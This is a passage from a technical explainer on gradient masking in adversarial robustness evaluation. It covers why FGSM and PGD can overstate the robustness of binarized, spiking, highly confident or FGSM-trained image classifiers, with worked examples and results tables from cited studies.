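|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 93.31 | 11.01 | 9.66 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Binary weights | 91.53 | 57.55 | 3.43 | 47.32 | 0.00 |
| Binary weights and activations | 89.69 | 79.92 | 15.39 | 78.01 | 0.02 |

The last column shows that the binarized network had almost no robustness, although a tester who ran only the standard attacks would have concluded that binarizing had made it far more robust. Rescaling did not change the stand-in derivative, so the stand-in was evidently good enough for an attack to succeed on nearly every image. The standard attacks had failed mainly because the gradient was too small to use, as Gupta and Ajanthan concluded. The network with only binary weights is further evidence of this, since it has no sign activations and FGSM still left it with an accuracy of 57.55%.

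The earlier *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (2017) proposed two possible causes: unusually large logits, about four times the size of those in comparable networks, and inherently discontinuous gradients. It described the discontinuity as the harder problem. Gupta and Ajanthan's results suggest that large logits were the main cause, at least on the networks they tested.

Binarization doesn't always have this effect. On a ResNet-50 with binary weights and activations, PGD cut accuracy to 0.49% without rescaling, although FGSM left it at 33.16%. Gupta and Ajanthan also report no masking in binarized ImageNet networks, which usually keep their first and last layers at full precision and include scaling factors between layers.

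### Spiking networks

The units of a spiking network imitate nerve cells. Each unit adds up its inputs over several time steps, and the running total is called its membrane potential. When the potential reaches a threshold, the unit outputs a 1, called a spike, and resets; otherwise it outputs a 0. Spiking networks appeal to designers of low-power chips because units that aren't spiking need little energy. *Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2020) notes that FGSM can't be applied to these networks directly, and uses a stand-in derivative, called a surrogate gradient, to run it.

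A common choice is the slope of an arctangent curve. If *u* is the membrane potential minus the threshold, the stand-in is

$$g(u) = \frac{\alpha}{2\left[1 + \left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}\alpha u\right)^2\right]},$$

where α sets how sharp the curve is. At α = 2, a unit at a distance of 1 from its threshold has a slope about 9% as large as that of a unit right at the threshold. At α = 10, this falls to 0.4%. A sharp curve is closer to the real step, but it nearly silences every unit that isn't about to fire or to stop firing, and backpropagation multiplies these small factors together layer after layer. A flat curve lets more of the gradient through but describes the network less accurately.

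The stand-in has no effect on the predictions, so a network released for use may not include one, and the tester has to choose. Lun, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, measured how much the choice matters. They trained a spiking ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to an accuracy of 94.72% and attacked it by FGSM with a budget of 8/255, changing only the stand-in:

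| Stand-in derivative used by FGSM | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Rectangle, width 0.5 | 27.20% |
| Triangle | 41.29% |
| Rectangle, width 1 (the one used in training) | 52.36% |
| Rectangle, width 2 | 64.13% |
| Arctangent | 68.56% |
| Bell curve fitted to the network's membrane potentials | 79.56% |

Every row used the same network, images and budget. A designer could have made the network look more robust by picking the narrow rectangle, and one who simply reused the training code would have missed many images on which the attack succeeds with a better stand-in. No fixed curve was reliably the best. When the researchers trained the network with the wider rectangle, that rectangle beat the arctangent by 73.03% to 59.41%.

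PGD narrowed the gap on this undefended network, succeeding on 99.81% of images with the training stand-in and 100% with the fitted curve. On a version that the researchers had trained on adversarial examples, the gap stayed wide, at 28.23% with the training stand-in and 62.16% with the fitted curve. PGD's many small steps made up for a poor stand-in on the undefended network but not on the adversarially trained one, and people are more likely to make robustness claims about adversarially trained networks.

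A stand-in derivative that trains a network well can still be a bad choice for attacking it. Training uses the derivative to adjust weights over thousands of images, while an attack needs the right signs for the pixels of one image. *Attacking the Spike* (Xu, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) tested seven stand-ins using a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It found that the choice greatly affected the attack's success, although earlier work had reported that it mattered little for training.

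More recent work adapts the stand-in during the attack. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) keep a running average of how far each unit's potential lies from its threshold, and lower α as that average grows. Units far from the threshold therefore get a flatter curve than units close to it, so that their gradient doesn't vanish. They combine this with an optimizer designed for inaccurate gradients.

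On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, at a budget of 8/255, the training stand-in gave a success rate of 75.11% with the new optimizer and 75.38% with the standard one. With the new optimizer, tuning a single sharpness value, α, for the whole network raised the rate to 84.04%, and adapting α for each unit raised it to 88.44%. The gain therefore came mostly from changing the stand-in rather than the optimizer, and a tester could get about two-thirds of it by trying different values of a single α. The success rate was still rising slowly after 1,000 steps, so even the best figure probably overstates the network's robustness.

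The gap was larger for a network built from parallel spiking neurons, a newer type with no fixed threshold or reset. The standard attack failed on 21.5% of images and the adaptive one on 1.4%. An attack designed for conventional spiking neurons failed on more than half.

Wang and colleagues also disagree with Lun and colleagues about the fitted bell curve. In Wang's tests on adversarially trained networks, the fitted curve was weaker than the training stand-in, at 69.31% against 75.38% on the main CIFAR-10 network. Wang and colleagues suggest that earlier comparisons favoured methods that raise the loss quickly at the start, because they stopped after 10 steps. The two groups also trained their networks with different budgets, 2/255 and 8/255, which could explain part of the disagreement. Relying on either method alone seems unwise.

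*Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) is more cautious and runs each attack, including FGSM, with several stand-ins in turn until one succeeds. Adding a stand-in can lower the measured robustness but not raise it, so a poor one only wastes computing time.

Claims that some spiking networks are naturally robust need this kind of test. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) found that one undefended design, SEW-ResNet, did about as well under attack as several leading defences. It links this to input gradients that are mostly zeros, and cites a theoretical result that the gap between adversarial and random vulnerability grows with the number of nonzero entries. But these gradients come from a stand-in. A zero entry may belong to a pixel that has little influence, or to one whose influence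 the stand-in misses, and FGSM leaves the pixel unchanged in both cases. Only attacks that use other stand-ins, or no gradient, could show which explanation is right.

### Inputs that can't change by epsilon

Some classifiers have a useful gradient but take inputs that can't change by small amounts. A text classifier represents each word as a list of numbers. FGSM can compute a gradient for those numbers, but changing each by ε usually gives a list that matches no word. Similarly, a malware detector might have a feature that is 1 if a program calls a particular system function and 0 if it doesn't. With a budget of 0.1, FGSM could change the 1 to 0.9, which describes no possible program. Counting that as a successful attack makes the detector look too weak, while rounding the feature back to 1 undoes the attack and makes the detector look too strong. Even a full change from 1 to 0 may be invalid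 if the program stops working without the call. Stored pixel values are also discrete, but a budget of 8/255 equals eight steps between values, so FGSM still produces a valid image.

Event cameras, which record changes in brightness, often supply spiking networks with frames of ones and zeros. A pixel can only be changed by flipping it, so it makes sense to limit an attack by its number of flips. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Adversarial Attack in Spiking Neural Networks with Spike-Compatible Gradient*, converted the gradient into flips, and flipped inputs at random when the gradient was all zeros. Lun and colleagues instead use the gradient only to shortlist pixels. Because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change and a flip is a change of 1, they flip each shortlisted pixel in turn and measure the change in loss. They keep the flips that help, then remove any that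 are unnecessary. Their attack succeeded on 82 of 100 correctly classified recordings with fewer than 800 flips, about 0.24% of the input.

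## Flat gradients in confident or saturated networks

Large logits were the main reason Gupta and Ajanthan's binarized networks looked robust. They can make any classifier look robust, even one that is smooth throughout, because cross-entropy flattens as a network becomes more confident.

### Probabilities minus label

Write *qₖ* for the probability that the network gives class *k*, and *pₖ* for the label, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. The rate at which the loss changes with the logit *zₖ* is

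$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = q_k - p_k .$$

In the example with the digits 3, 5 and 8, the logits 5, 2 and 1 gave the correct class, 3, a probability of 0.94. The gradient of the loss with respect to those logits is (−0.064, 0.047, 0.017). Raising the logit of the 3 lowers the loss, and raising either of the others increases it. The entries add up to zero because the probabilities add up to 1.

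The correct class's entry depends only on the logit margin *m*:

$$q_y - 1 = -\frac{e^{-m}}{1+e^{-m}} .$$

Once the margin is above 3 or so, this is close to −e^(−m). The other entries are positive and add up to the same size. To get the input gradient, backpropagation multiplies each entry by the gradient of its logit with respect to the pixels, then adds up the results:

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_k (q_k - p_k)\,\nabla_x z_k .$$

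Every term therefore contains a factor no larger than e^(−m), which is about 0.000045 at a margin of 10, 2 × 10⁻⁹ at 20 and 2 × 10⁻²² at 50.

Only images that the network classifies correctly have this problem. If the network is confidently wrong, the correct class's entry is close to −1 and the gradient is large. The problem rarely affects training, since the weights need little adjustment for images that the network already classifies correctly, but it does affect robustness tests, which start from those images.

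Shrinking gradients affect FGSM because computers store numbers with limited range and precision. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so the shrinking wouldn't matter in exact arithmetic.

### The two-pixel classifier multiplied by 200

The two-pixel linear classifier gave the image (0.5, 0.4) a score of 0.6. Suppose we replace the score with two logits, equal to 100 times the score for the positive class and −100 times the score for the other. This image's logits are then 60 and −60, and the margin between them is 120, which is 200 times the old score. Every image keeps its class, because multiplying a score by a positive number doesn't change its sign.

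The exact input gradient is

$$-e^{-120} \times (400,\,-200) \approx (-3.1\times 10^{-50},\; 1.5\times 10^{-50}),$$

which has the same signs as the gradient of the original classifier. But the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. The computer stores e^(−120) as 0, the whole gradient comes out as exactly 0, and FGSM returns the original image.

The image (0.25, 0.65) still fools the classifier at a budget of 0.25. Its old score of −0.15 becomes logits of −15 and 15, so the classifier gives the wrong class a probability less than a trillionth below 1.

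PGD from a random start would do better here. In at least a third of cases, the random change would lower the margin below 88, where the gradient is large enough to store.

### Defensive distillation

Training can produce the same multiplication. Nicolas Papernot and other researchers published a defence called defensive distillation in 2016, which relies on a softmax with a temperature *T*:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(z,T)_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

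*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* describes how defensive distillation works. The defender trains a network at a high temperature and records its output probabilities for each training image. The defender then trains a second network of the same size to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature. Before using the second network, the defender sets its temperature back to 1. According to *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016), this last step is meant to make the predictions more confident.

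At a temperature of 100, a network needs logits of 500 and 0 to produce the probabilities that an ordinary network gets from logits of 5 and 0. Training therefore makes the logits roughly 100 times larger. They stay that large when the temperature returns to 1, and the change in temperature doesn't alter any predicted class. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) uses the same temperature to explain why a computer can't find the gradient.

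The defence stopped FGSM, and *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) still calls it effective against white-box FGSM, but notes that other attacks succeed against it. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had already divided the logits by *T* before computing the gradient, which undoes the multiplication. They concluded that a distilled network was no more secure than an ordinary one.

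The attack that Papernot's group had used failed for a different reason. It used the gradients of the logits, so very small probabilities didn't affect it, but it treated equal changes in any two logits as equally important. Lowering the highest logit from 10 to 0 can change the prediction, while raising another from −100 to −90 has practically no effect. The attack could therefore miss adversarial examples.

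### Where the rounding starts

A gradient can mislead FGSM even when it isn't zero. Barron and colleagues show that standard software rounds the gradient's entry for the correct class to zero long before it does so for the other classes.

A 32-bit floating-point number keeps about seven significant digits down to about 10⁻³⁸, so a gradient isn't inaccurate just because it is small. Accuracy suffers when the software adds a small number to a much larger one. The next 32-bit number above 1 is about 1.00000012, so adding anything less than half that gap to 1 gives exactly 1.

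Softmax code normally subtracts the largest logit from all the logits to prevent overflow. The correct class then contributes exactly 1 to the sum of exponentials, and the other classes together contribute e^(−m). Once the margin m exceeds about 16.6, the sum rounds to 1, so the correct class's probability is exactly 1 and its gradient entry, the probability minus the label, is 0. The software computes the other classes' entries without adding them to 1, so they stay nonzero until the exponentials become too small to store, at a margin of about 88.

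Barron and colleagues give the example of logits 9, −9 and −9, with a margin of 17.3. The exact gradient is about −3.0 × 10⁻⁸ for the correct class and 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ for each of the others. Standard code returns 0 for both the loss and the correct class's gradient, but computes the other two gradient entries accurately.

In 32-bit arithmetic, FGSM can therefore behave in three ways:

| Logit margin | Correct class's entry | Other classes' entries | Result for FGSM |
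|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 16.6 | Present, but rough near the limit | Accurate | Signs usually right |
| About 16.6 to 88 | Zero | Accurate | Signs may be wrong |
| Above about 88 | Zero | Zero | Image unchanged |

The upper limit varies a little with how the system handles numbers below 10⁻³⁸. Some systems store them with fewer digits, which raises the limit to a margin of about 104, while others replace them with zero.

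The lower limit is about 36.7 for 64-bit numbers but only 5.5 for bf16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning. A margin of 5.5 corresponds to a confidence of just 99.6%, so a tester who runs a network in bf16 should check that the software computes the loss in 32-bit numbers.

The relative error grows gradually as the margin approaches the limit. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, compare the largest possible rounding error, which they treat as fixed at 2⁻²³ for 32-bit numbers, with the part of the gradient that raises the second-highest logit relative to the highest. That part shrinks as confidence rises, so the worst-case relative error grows. At a margin of 15, for example, rounding the sum of exponentials can already put the correct class's entry off by almost a fifth.

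Captum's FGSM stops working sooner because it ignores gradient entries below a cut-off. If the logits change by about 1 for each unit change in a pixel, it starts leaving images unchanged at a margin of about 14.

Barron and colleagues also examined how margins grew as small networks learned modular arithmetic. With Adam, a common training algorithm, and a penalty on large weights, margins settled at about 18, just above the 32-bit limit. Without the penalty, they kept growing. The researchers consider such extreme margins uncommon in standard large-scale training, so a tester should measure margins rather than assume every confident network has this problem.

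### A gradient with the wrong signs

Barron and colleagues study training and don't discuss attacks. The following example is a calculation based on their formula, not one of their results.

Take a network with two classes and two pixels. The correct class's logit has the gradient (3, 1), which means that it rises by 3 for each unit increase in the first pixel and by 1 for each unit increase in the second. The rival's logit has the gradient (1, 2). At a margin of 20, the exact input gradient is

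$$e^{-20} \times \big[(1,2)-(3,1)\big] = e^{-20} \times (-2,\,1).$$

The signs are (−1, +1), so FGSM should darken the first pixel and brighten the second. This would lower the margin by 3ε.

In 32-bit arithmetic, the correct class's entry is zero and only the rival's part remains:

$$e^{-20} \times (1,\,2).$$

The signs are now (+1, +1). FGSM brightens both pixels, which raises the rival's logit by 3ε but the correct class's logit by 4ε. The margin increases by ε, so the attack makes the classifier more confident in the right answer.

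Suppose all four slopes were 100 times larger and the budget were 0.1. With the exact gradient, FGSM would lower the margin from 20 to −10 and flip the class. With the computed gradient, it would raise the margin to 30 and leave the class unchanged. PGD from the original image would also fail, because each step would start from a margin above 16.6 and use the same wrong signs.

Whether the signs come out wrong depends on how much the logits move together. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so the exact gradient ignores any such shared movement, but after the rounding, the computed gradient includes it. In this example, brightening either pixel raises both logits, and FGSM treats that shared rise as if it increased the loss.

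The multiplied two-pixel classifier's logits are exact opposites, so they never move in the same direction, and the rival's part of the gradient has the right signs on its own. Because 64-bit arithmetic can represent e^(−120), FGSM would flip the class at that precision even though the correct class's entry still rounds to zero.

### Undefended image networks

Defensive distillation made the logits large through an unusual training procedure, but ordinary training can do it too. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, trained a small CIFAR-10 network with no defence and no penalty on large weights. They then attacked it with FGSM at a budget of 8/255 and compared the images on which the attack succeeded with those on which it failed:

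| Average before the attack | FGSM succeeded | FGSM failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two highest logits | 7.20 | 18.73 |
| Loss | 0.0643 | 0.0011 |
| Length of the input gradient | 2.07 | 0.034 |

The network might have been harder to fool where it was more confident, so this doesn't prove that flat gradients caused the failures. Lee and Chandrakasan therefore attacked the surviving images again, aiming at the second most likely class, for which the loss isn't close to zero. Robust accuracy fell from 14.04% to 3.08%, so nearly four-fifths of the images that survived the ordinary attack had adversarial examples within the same budget. Dividing the logits by 10 instead of changing the target gave a robust accuracy of 3.51%.

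They found that the effect was smaller on some other undefended networks and larger on others. The table shows robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255, before and after the second attack. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Network and data | FGSM | FGSM, then second attack |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 19.50% | 10.79% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 21.90% | 11.34% |
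| Wide ResNet, SVHN | 49.74% | 45.46% |
| VGG-11, TinyImageNet | 11.32% | 7.44% |
| Wide ResNet, TinyImageNet | 19.78% | 3.36% |

Some of each drop probably comes from having a second try, because changing the target also changes the attack's direction, which can help even when the first gradient was accurate. Still, the size of the drop varied with training as the explanation predicts. The second attack lowered robust accuracy by 8.71 percentage points for the small CIFAR-10 network, by only 4.48 points with a penalty on large weights, and by 19.48 points with layers four times as wide.

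Flat gradients can also distort comparisons between networks. When Lee and Chandrakasan removed more than 90% of the weights of a Wide ResNet trained without a weight penalty, its robust accuracy appeared to fall by more than 25 points under ordinary PGD, but by only about one point under their improved attacks. The full network had looked robust mostly because its loss was close to zero, and removing weights reduced that effect.

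FGSM gave the wrong ranking for two training methods. One method limits how much each layer can amplify its input, and the other penalizes large input gradients. Under FGSM, the first network's accuracy was 31.50% and the second's was 24.93%. Attacks that also corrected for kinks in the network's functions reduced these to 9.86% and 23.18%.

### Ballot marks

The most extreme published case comes from classifiers that decide whether each bubble on a scanned election ballot is blank or marked. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained six kinds of classifier, without defences, on greyscale images of 40 by 50 pixels. They stress that none of their models runs in a real voting machine.

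They trained each kind of classifier twice, once on each of two datasets. Gray-B contains 42,679 images of clearly blank or clearly filled bubbles. Gray-C adds 423,703 artificial marks, called swatches, designed to lie close to the border between a mark and a blank. The convolutional networks trained on either dataset correctly classified at least 99.9% of the ordinary bubbles in the validation set.

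To look for flat gradients, Mahmood and colleagues ran PGD on 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles that each model had classified correctly. They counted a gradient as zero only if every entry was exactly 0. The counts at the first step were:

| Model | Training data | Marked bubbles, of 500 | Blank bubbles, of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | Gray-B | 0 | 0 |
| SimpleCNN (three convolutional layers) | Gray-B | 500 | 0 |
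| ResNet-20 | Gray-B | 500 | 500 |
| Linear support vector machine | Gray-C | 0 | 0 |
| SimpleCNN | Gray-C | 498 | 0 |
| ResNet-20 | Gray-C | 23 | 156 |

The task is easy, and SimpleCNN and ResNet-20 were trained with Adam and no penalty on large weights. Barron and colleagues saw margins keep growing under these conditions. According to Mahmood and colleagues, a random start doesn't reliably avoid zero gradients, because they are so common that the attack can still reach them afterwards.

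They traced the cause by comparing two similar-looking swatches. The gradient was zero for the swatch to which ResNet-20 gave logits of 49.2 and −48.6, but nonzero for the one with logits of 18.5 and −18.1. The first swatch has a margin of 97.8, so the softmax probability of the other class should be about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. Some systems store numbers this small with fewer digits and others replace them with zero, so the same test might not give an exact zero on every machine.

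The second swatch has a margin of 36.6, and 32-bit arithmetic can store the rival's probability of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶. But the margin is far above 16.6, so the correct class's gradient entry has probably rounded to zero. A tester who checked only for all-zero gradients would miss this.

Mahmood and colleagues also suspect TensorFloat-32, a faster number format that PyTorch uses by default for convolutions on recent NVIDIA chips. It keeps fewer digits than ordinary 32-bit numbers, so it makes the logits less accurate. But it covers the same range of sizes, so it shouldn't by itself turn small numbers into zero.

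They then attacked the models with APGD, the version of PGD that AutoAttack uses. They ran it once with cross-entropy and once with a loss based directly on the difference between the two logits, which doesn't flatten out at high confidence. They also ran FGSM on ResNet-20 with cross-entropy. The robust accuracies of the ResNet-20 trained on Gray-C were:

| Budget | FGSM, cross-entropy | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, logit loss |
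|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.721 | 0.168 | 0 |
| 8/255 | 0.751 | 0.304 | 0 |
| 16/255 | 0.668 | 0.647 | 0 |
| 32/255 | 0.652 | 0.647 | 0 |
| 64/255 | 0.642 | 0.645 | 0 |
| 255/255 | 0.480 | 0.644 | 0 |

At 255/255, the attacker can replace any image with any other, so a filled bubble can become a blank one. A robust accuracy of 64.4% at that budget can only mean the attack failed. The logit loss shows the network had no robustness on these images even at 4/255, where FGSM left it with 72.1% accuracy.

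The ResNet-20 trained on Gray-B had more zero gradients but gave quite different results:

| Budget | FGSM, cross-entropy | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8/255 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 16/255 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| 32/255 | 0.924 | 1.000 | 0.921 |
| 64/255 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 255/255 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0 |

At 8/255, this network keeps its perfect score under both losses. A zero gradient makes the cross-entropy test worthless, but it doesn't show that the classifier is weak. The stronger attack found no adversarial examples at small budgets either, although its result is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

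The FGSM column is hard to reconcile with the count of zero gradients. If the gradient is zero on all 1,000 images, FGSM can't change any of them, and the score should stay at 1.000 at every budget. Instead it falls almost exactly as the logit-loss score does. The FGSM run may have used a different loss or numerical setting from the one the paper states. Until someone repeats the run, these figures are poor evidence that FGSM works on networks with flat gradients.

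SimpleCNN's results fit the explanation much better. When it was trained on Gray-C and attacked at 32/255, its robust accuracy was 0.498 with cross-entropy and 0 with the logit loss. The 0.498 matches the number of marked bubbles with zero gradients at the first step, which was 498 out of 1,000 images. The cross-entropy attack evidently succeeded on the blank bubbles and failed on almost all the marked ones.

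The choice of loss made no visible difference to the linear support vector machine and very little to CaiT, one of the study's two transformer networks. The other, Twins, had no robustness on Gray-C at 8/255 under either loss. At 4/255, however, its robustness was 0.243 under cross-entropy and 0.011 under the logit loss, so a network can look more robust than it is even when its score falls to zero at a larger perturbation.

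Lee and Chandrakasan described gradient masking in undefended networks five years before Mahmood and colleagues, who believe that they were the first to observe it. However, Lee and Chandrakasan reported losses close to zero rather than whole test sets with gradients of exactly zero.

### Saturated units and radial basis functions

Gradients can also go flat inside the network. A sigmoid unit maps its input *a* to σ(*a*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*)), which lies between 0 and 1. Its slope is σ(*a*)(1 − σ(*a*)), which is 0.25 at an input of 0, about 0.0066 at 5 and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at 20. A unit is saturated when its input is so far from 0 that small changes to the input hardly change the output. Backpropagation multiplies these slopes from layer to layer, so a few saturated layers can make the gradient extremely small.

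Rounding affects these units much as it affects softmax. At an input of 20, the output rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the computed slope is exactly 0. At −20, the output is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which 32-bit arithmetic can store accurately, so the computed slope stays above 0. Dividing the logits by a constant, which works against defensive distillation, can't restore a gradient that has become zero at a hidden unit.

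Goodfellow and colleagues noted in 2014 that designers tune sigmoid networks to stay mostly unsaturated because this makes training easier, and argued that near-linear behaviour makes networks vulnerable to attack. In 2017, Aran Nayebi and Surya Ganguli proposed training networks to be highly saturated as a defence, and reported strong resistance to gradient-based attacks on MNIST. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge replied the same year that the attacks had failed because of the limited precision of the gradient computation. Once they stabilized the gradient, the attacks succeeded.

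The radial basis function (RBF) network from 2014 is a less clear case. Its confidence was almost zero on the FGSM images that fooled it, although Goodfellow and colleagues reported an average of 60.6% on ordinary test images. In the simplest case, with μ as the point that the network has learned and β as a positive constant, the probability of a class is

$$p = e^{-\beta\|x-\mu\|_2^2}.$$

Far from μ, both the probability and its slope are close to zero, so an attack that tries to lower *p* directly would have almost no gradient to work with. Cross-entropy takes the logarithm, which cancels the exponential:

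$$-\ln p = \beta\|x-\mu\|_2^2 .$$

The gradient of this loss is 2β(*x* − μ), which grows with distance from μ and is zero only at μ. The same network can therefore have a flat gradient under one loss and a useful one under another, provided the software computes the logarithm directly instead of first rounding *p* to zero. The network's error rate under FGSM is not enough to determine how much of its apparent resistance came from flat gradients.

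Goodfellow and colleagues also tried deeper networks built from RBF and other quadratic units. Every model that suppressed its response to unfamiliar inputs strongly enough to resist the attack also had a high error rate on its training data. They trained these models by gradient descent, which depends on a useful gradient as much as FGSM does.

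## Gradients that exist but point the wrong way

If the loss curves within a distance ε of the input, FGSM's step can lower it instead of raising it, even when the gradient is non-zero and computed correctly.

### One pixel and a curved loss

Suppose an attacker can change a single pixel by an amount *d*, and that this changes the loss by

$$L(d) = -d + 200d^3 .$$

At the original image, where *d* is 0, the slope is −1, so darkening the pixel slightly raises the loss. With a budget of 0.1, FGSM darkens the pixel by the full 0.1. This changes the loss by 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the attack helps the classifier. Brightening the pixel by 0.1 would have raised the loss by 0.1.

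Smaller steps don't solve the problem. The slope is −1 + 600*d*², which is zero at *d* = ±0.041. An attack that starts at 0 and takes small steps darkens the pixel as far as −0.041, where the loss has risen by 0.027, and stops there because the loss falls on both sides. If the class flips only when the loss rises by 0.05, FGSM and the small-step attack both fail, although +0.1 is an adversarial example.

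Starting the attack at a random point helps. If the starting point is chosen uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1, small steps lead to +0.1 whenever it is above 0.041, which happens about 30% of the time. With ten independent starts, at least one reaches +0.1 about 97% of the time. Random starts may not work as well on an image with thousands of pixels, because only a tiny fraction of the possible starting points may lead to an adversarial example.

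The budget also affects whether a test of the same classifier is accurate or misleading. At a budget of 0.04, FGSM reaches the highest loss available. Above 0.071 its step lowers the loss, and above 0.082 even the small steps miss the highest loss.

### Why training on FGSM examples bends the loss

Adversarial training on FGSM examples lowers the loss at one point near each image, the point where FGSM lands. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that a flexible network can achieve this in two ways. It can become robust, with low loss everywhere within the perturbation budget, or its loss surface can curve so that FGSM lands on a harmless point.

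The one-pixel loss illustrates the second outcome. FGSM moves to −0.1 and never reaches +0.1. The loss at −0.1 is lower than at the original image, so training has nothing to correct.

Label leaking, in which a network identifies the true label from the pattern of changes FGSM makes, also makes the loss low at the point FGSM reaches. Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies the attacked image made using the true label but misclassifies the one made without it. In the MNIST classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM examples, they found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at a budget of 0.3. Nobody had noticed the leaking because it was too rare to make the attacked images easier to classify than the originals.

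The effect was much larger on ImageNet. After 90,000 training steps, a network trained on FGSM examples made with the true label correctly classified 85.3% of FGSM images at a budget of 8/255. Under the same attack, a network trained on FGSM examples made with the predicted label classified 40.9% correctly, and one with no adversarial training classified 37.9% correctly. Most of the first network's apparent gain therefore seems to have come from leaked labels.

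Withholding the true label from the attack prevents label leaking, but the loss can still curve sharply. Kurakin and colleagues trained another ImageNet network on one-step examples aimed at the least likely class, which don't require the true label. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, the network classified 73.9% of such examples correctly. When the attack took 20 small steps towards the same class, accuracy was 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for an undefended network.

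### Networks that resist their own examples

Tramèr and colleagues examined this kind of network to find out why one step failed. On 1,000 test images, the one-step attack on an undefended network reached on average 19% of the loss that a many-step attack reached. On the trained network it reached 7%. The cosine similarity between the one-step and many-step changes fell from 0.13 to 0.02. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two lists of numbers that point the same way, 0 for lists at right angles and −1 for opposites.)

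Flat gradients can't explain this, because the input gradient was longer on average on the trained network (0.17) than on the undefended one (0.10).

If a network's own gradients are misleading, examples made on another network may work better. The trained network misclassified 22.0% of unchanged images, 26.6% of its own one-step examples at a budget of 16/256, and 36.3% of the examples made on an undefended network of a different design. This contradicts Kurakin and colleagues, who had expected the trained network to resist attacks made on other networks. Examples made on the trained network were also weaker against other networks, so training had weakened the attack itself, not just taught the network to resist it. An undefended network misclassified 31.1% of these examples, compared with 39.2% of those made on the trained network's undefended counterpart.

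Tramèr and colleagues then proposed a random-start version of FGSM, which first moves every pixel up or down by α at random and computes the gradient at the new point:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\text{random noise}), \qquad x_{\mathrm{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(x',y)\big).$$

The final image stays within the budget, and the attack still needs only one gradient. In the one-pixel case with α at half the budget, the random move goes to +0.05 or −0.05. The slope is positive at both points, so the attack ends at +0.1 or back at 0. It therefore succeeds half the time, while plain FGSM always fails.

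On ImageNet they used the same random start with the attack aimed at the least likely class. These are the resulting error rates:

| Attack, budget 16/256 | Undefended network | Trained on one-step examples |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random move, then one step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

On the undefended network, two gradient steps beat a random step followed by one gradient step, as expected. On the trained network, using half the budget on a random step worked better, so the gradient at the original image was a worse guide than a random direction. This did not hold on a second network trained the same way, where two gradient steps were slightly stronger, at 41.6% against 37.5%.

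They repeated the experiment on MNIST with FGSM itself, at a budget of 0.3. During training they used the predicted label to prevent label leaking, so leaked labels are unlikely to explain these error rates:

| Network trained on FGSM examples | FGSM | Random-start FGSM | Strongest FGSM examples from another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two convolutional layers | 2.2% | 14.8% | 10.7% |
| Three convolutional layers | 4.3% | 40.6% | 17.9% |
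| The same, with input dropout | 11.6% | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| Convolutional, with tanh units | 3.7% | 17.1% | 29.3% |
| Fully connected | 25.5% | 47.5% | 32.1% |

Input dropout, which randomly removes pixels during training, accounts for the difference between the second and third rows. A tester who ran only FGSM on the network trained without dropout would have reported an error rate of 4.3%, when the true rate was at least 40.6%. Tramèr and colleagues think dropout helped by making the training examples more varied, but it helped the other designs only marginally.

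They proposed taking some of the adversarial training examples from other, fixed networks, so that the network being trained can't weaken the attack by distorting its own loss surface. One ImageNet network trained this way misclassified 43.3% of its own one-step examples, compared with 26.6% for a network trained without the other networks' examples. But its worst error rate on examples transferred from other networks was lower, at 33.4% rather than 40.8%. A tester who compared the two networks by running a one-step attack on each would have picked the one that was weaker against transferred examples. Neither network resisted attacks that used its own gradients with a random start or many steps.

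### Catastrophic overfitting

The loss can suddenly become more curved during training. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) introduced the term catastrophic overfitting for a collapse in which a network training on FGSM examples drops to 0% accuracy under PGD. Its accuracy under FGSM stays high or, according to *SORA* (2026), rises quickly. Because training uses only FGSM examples, the training accuracy does not reveal the collapse.

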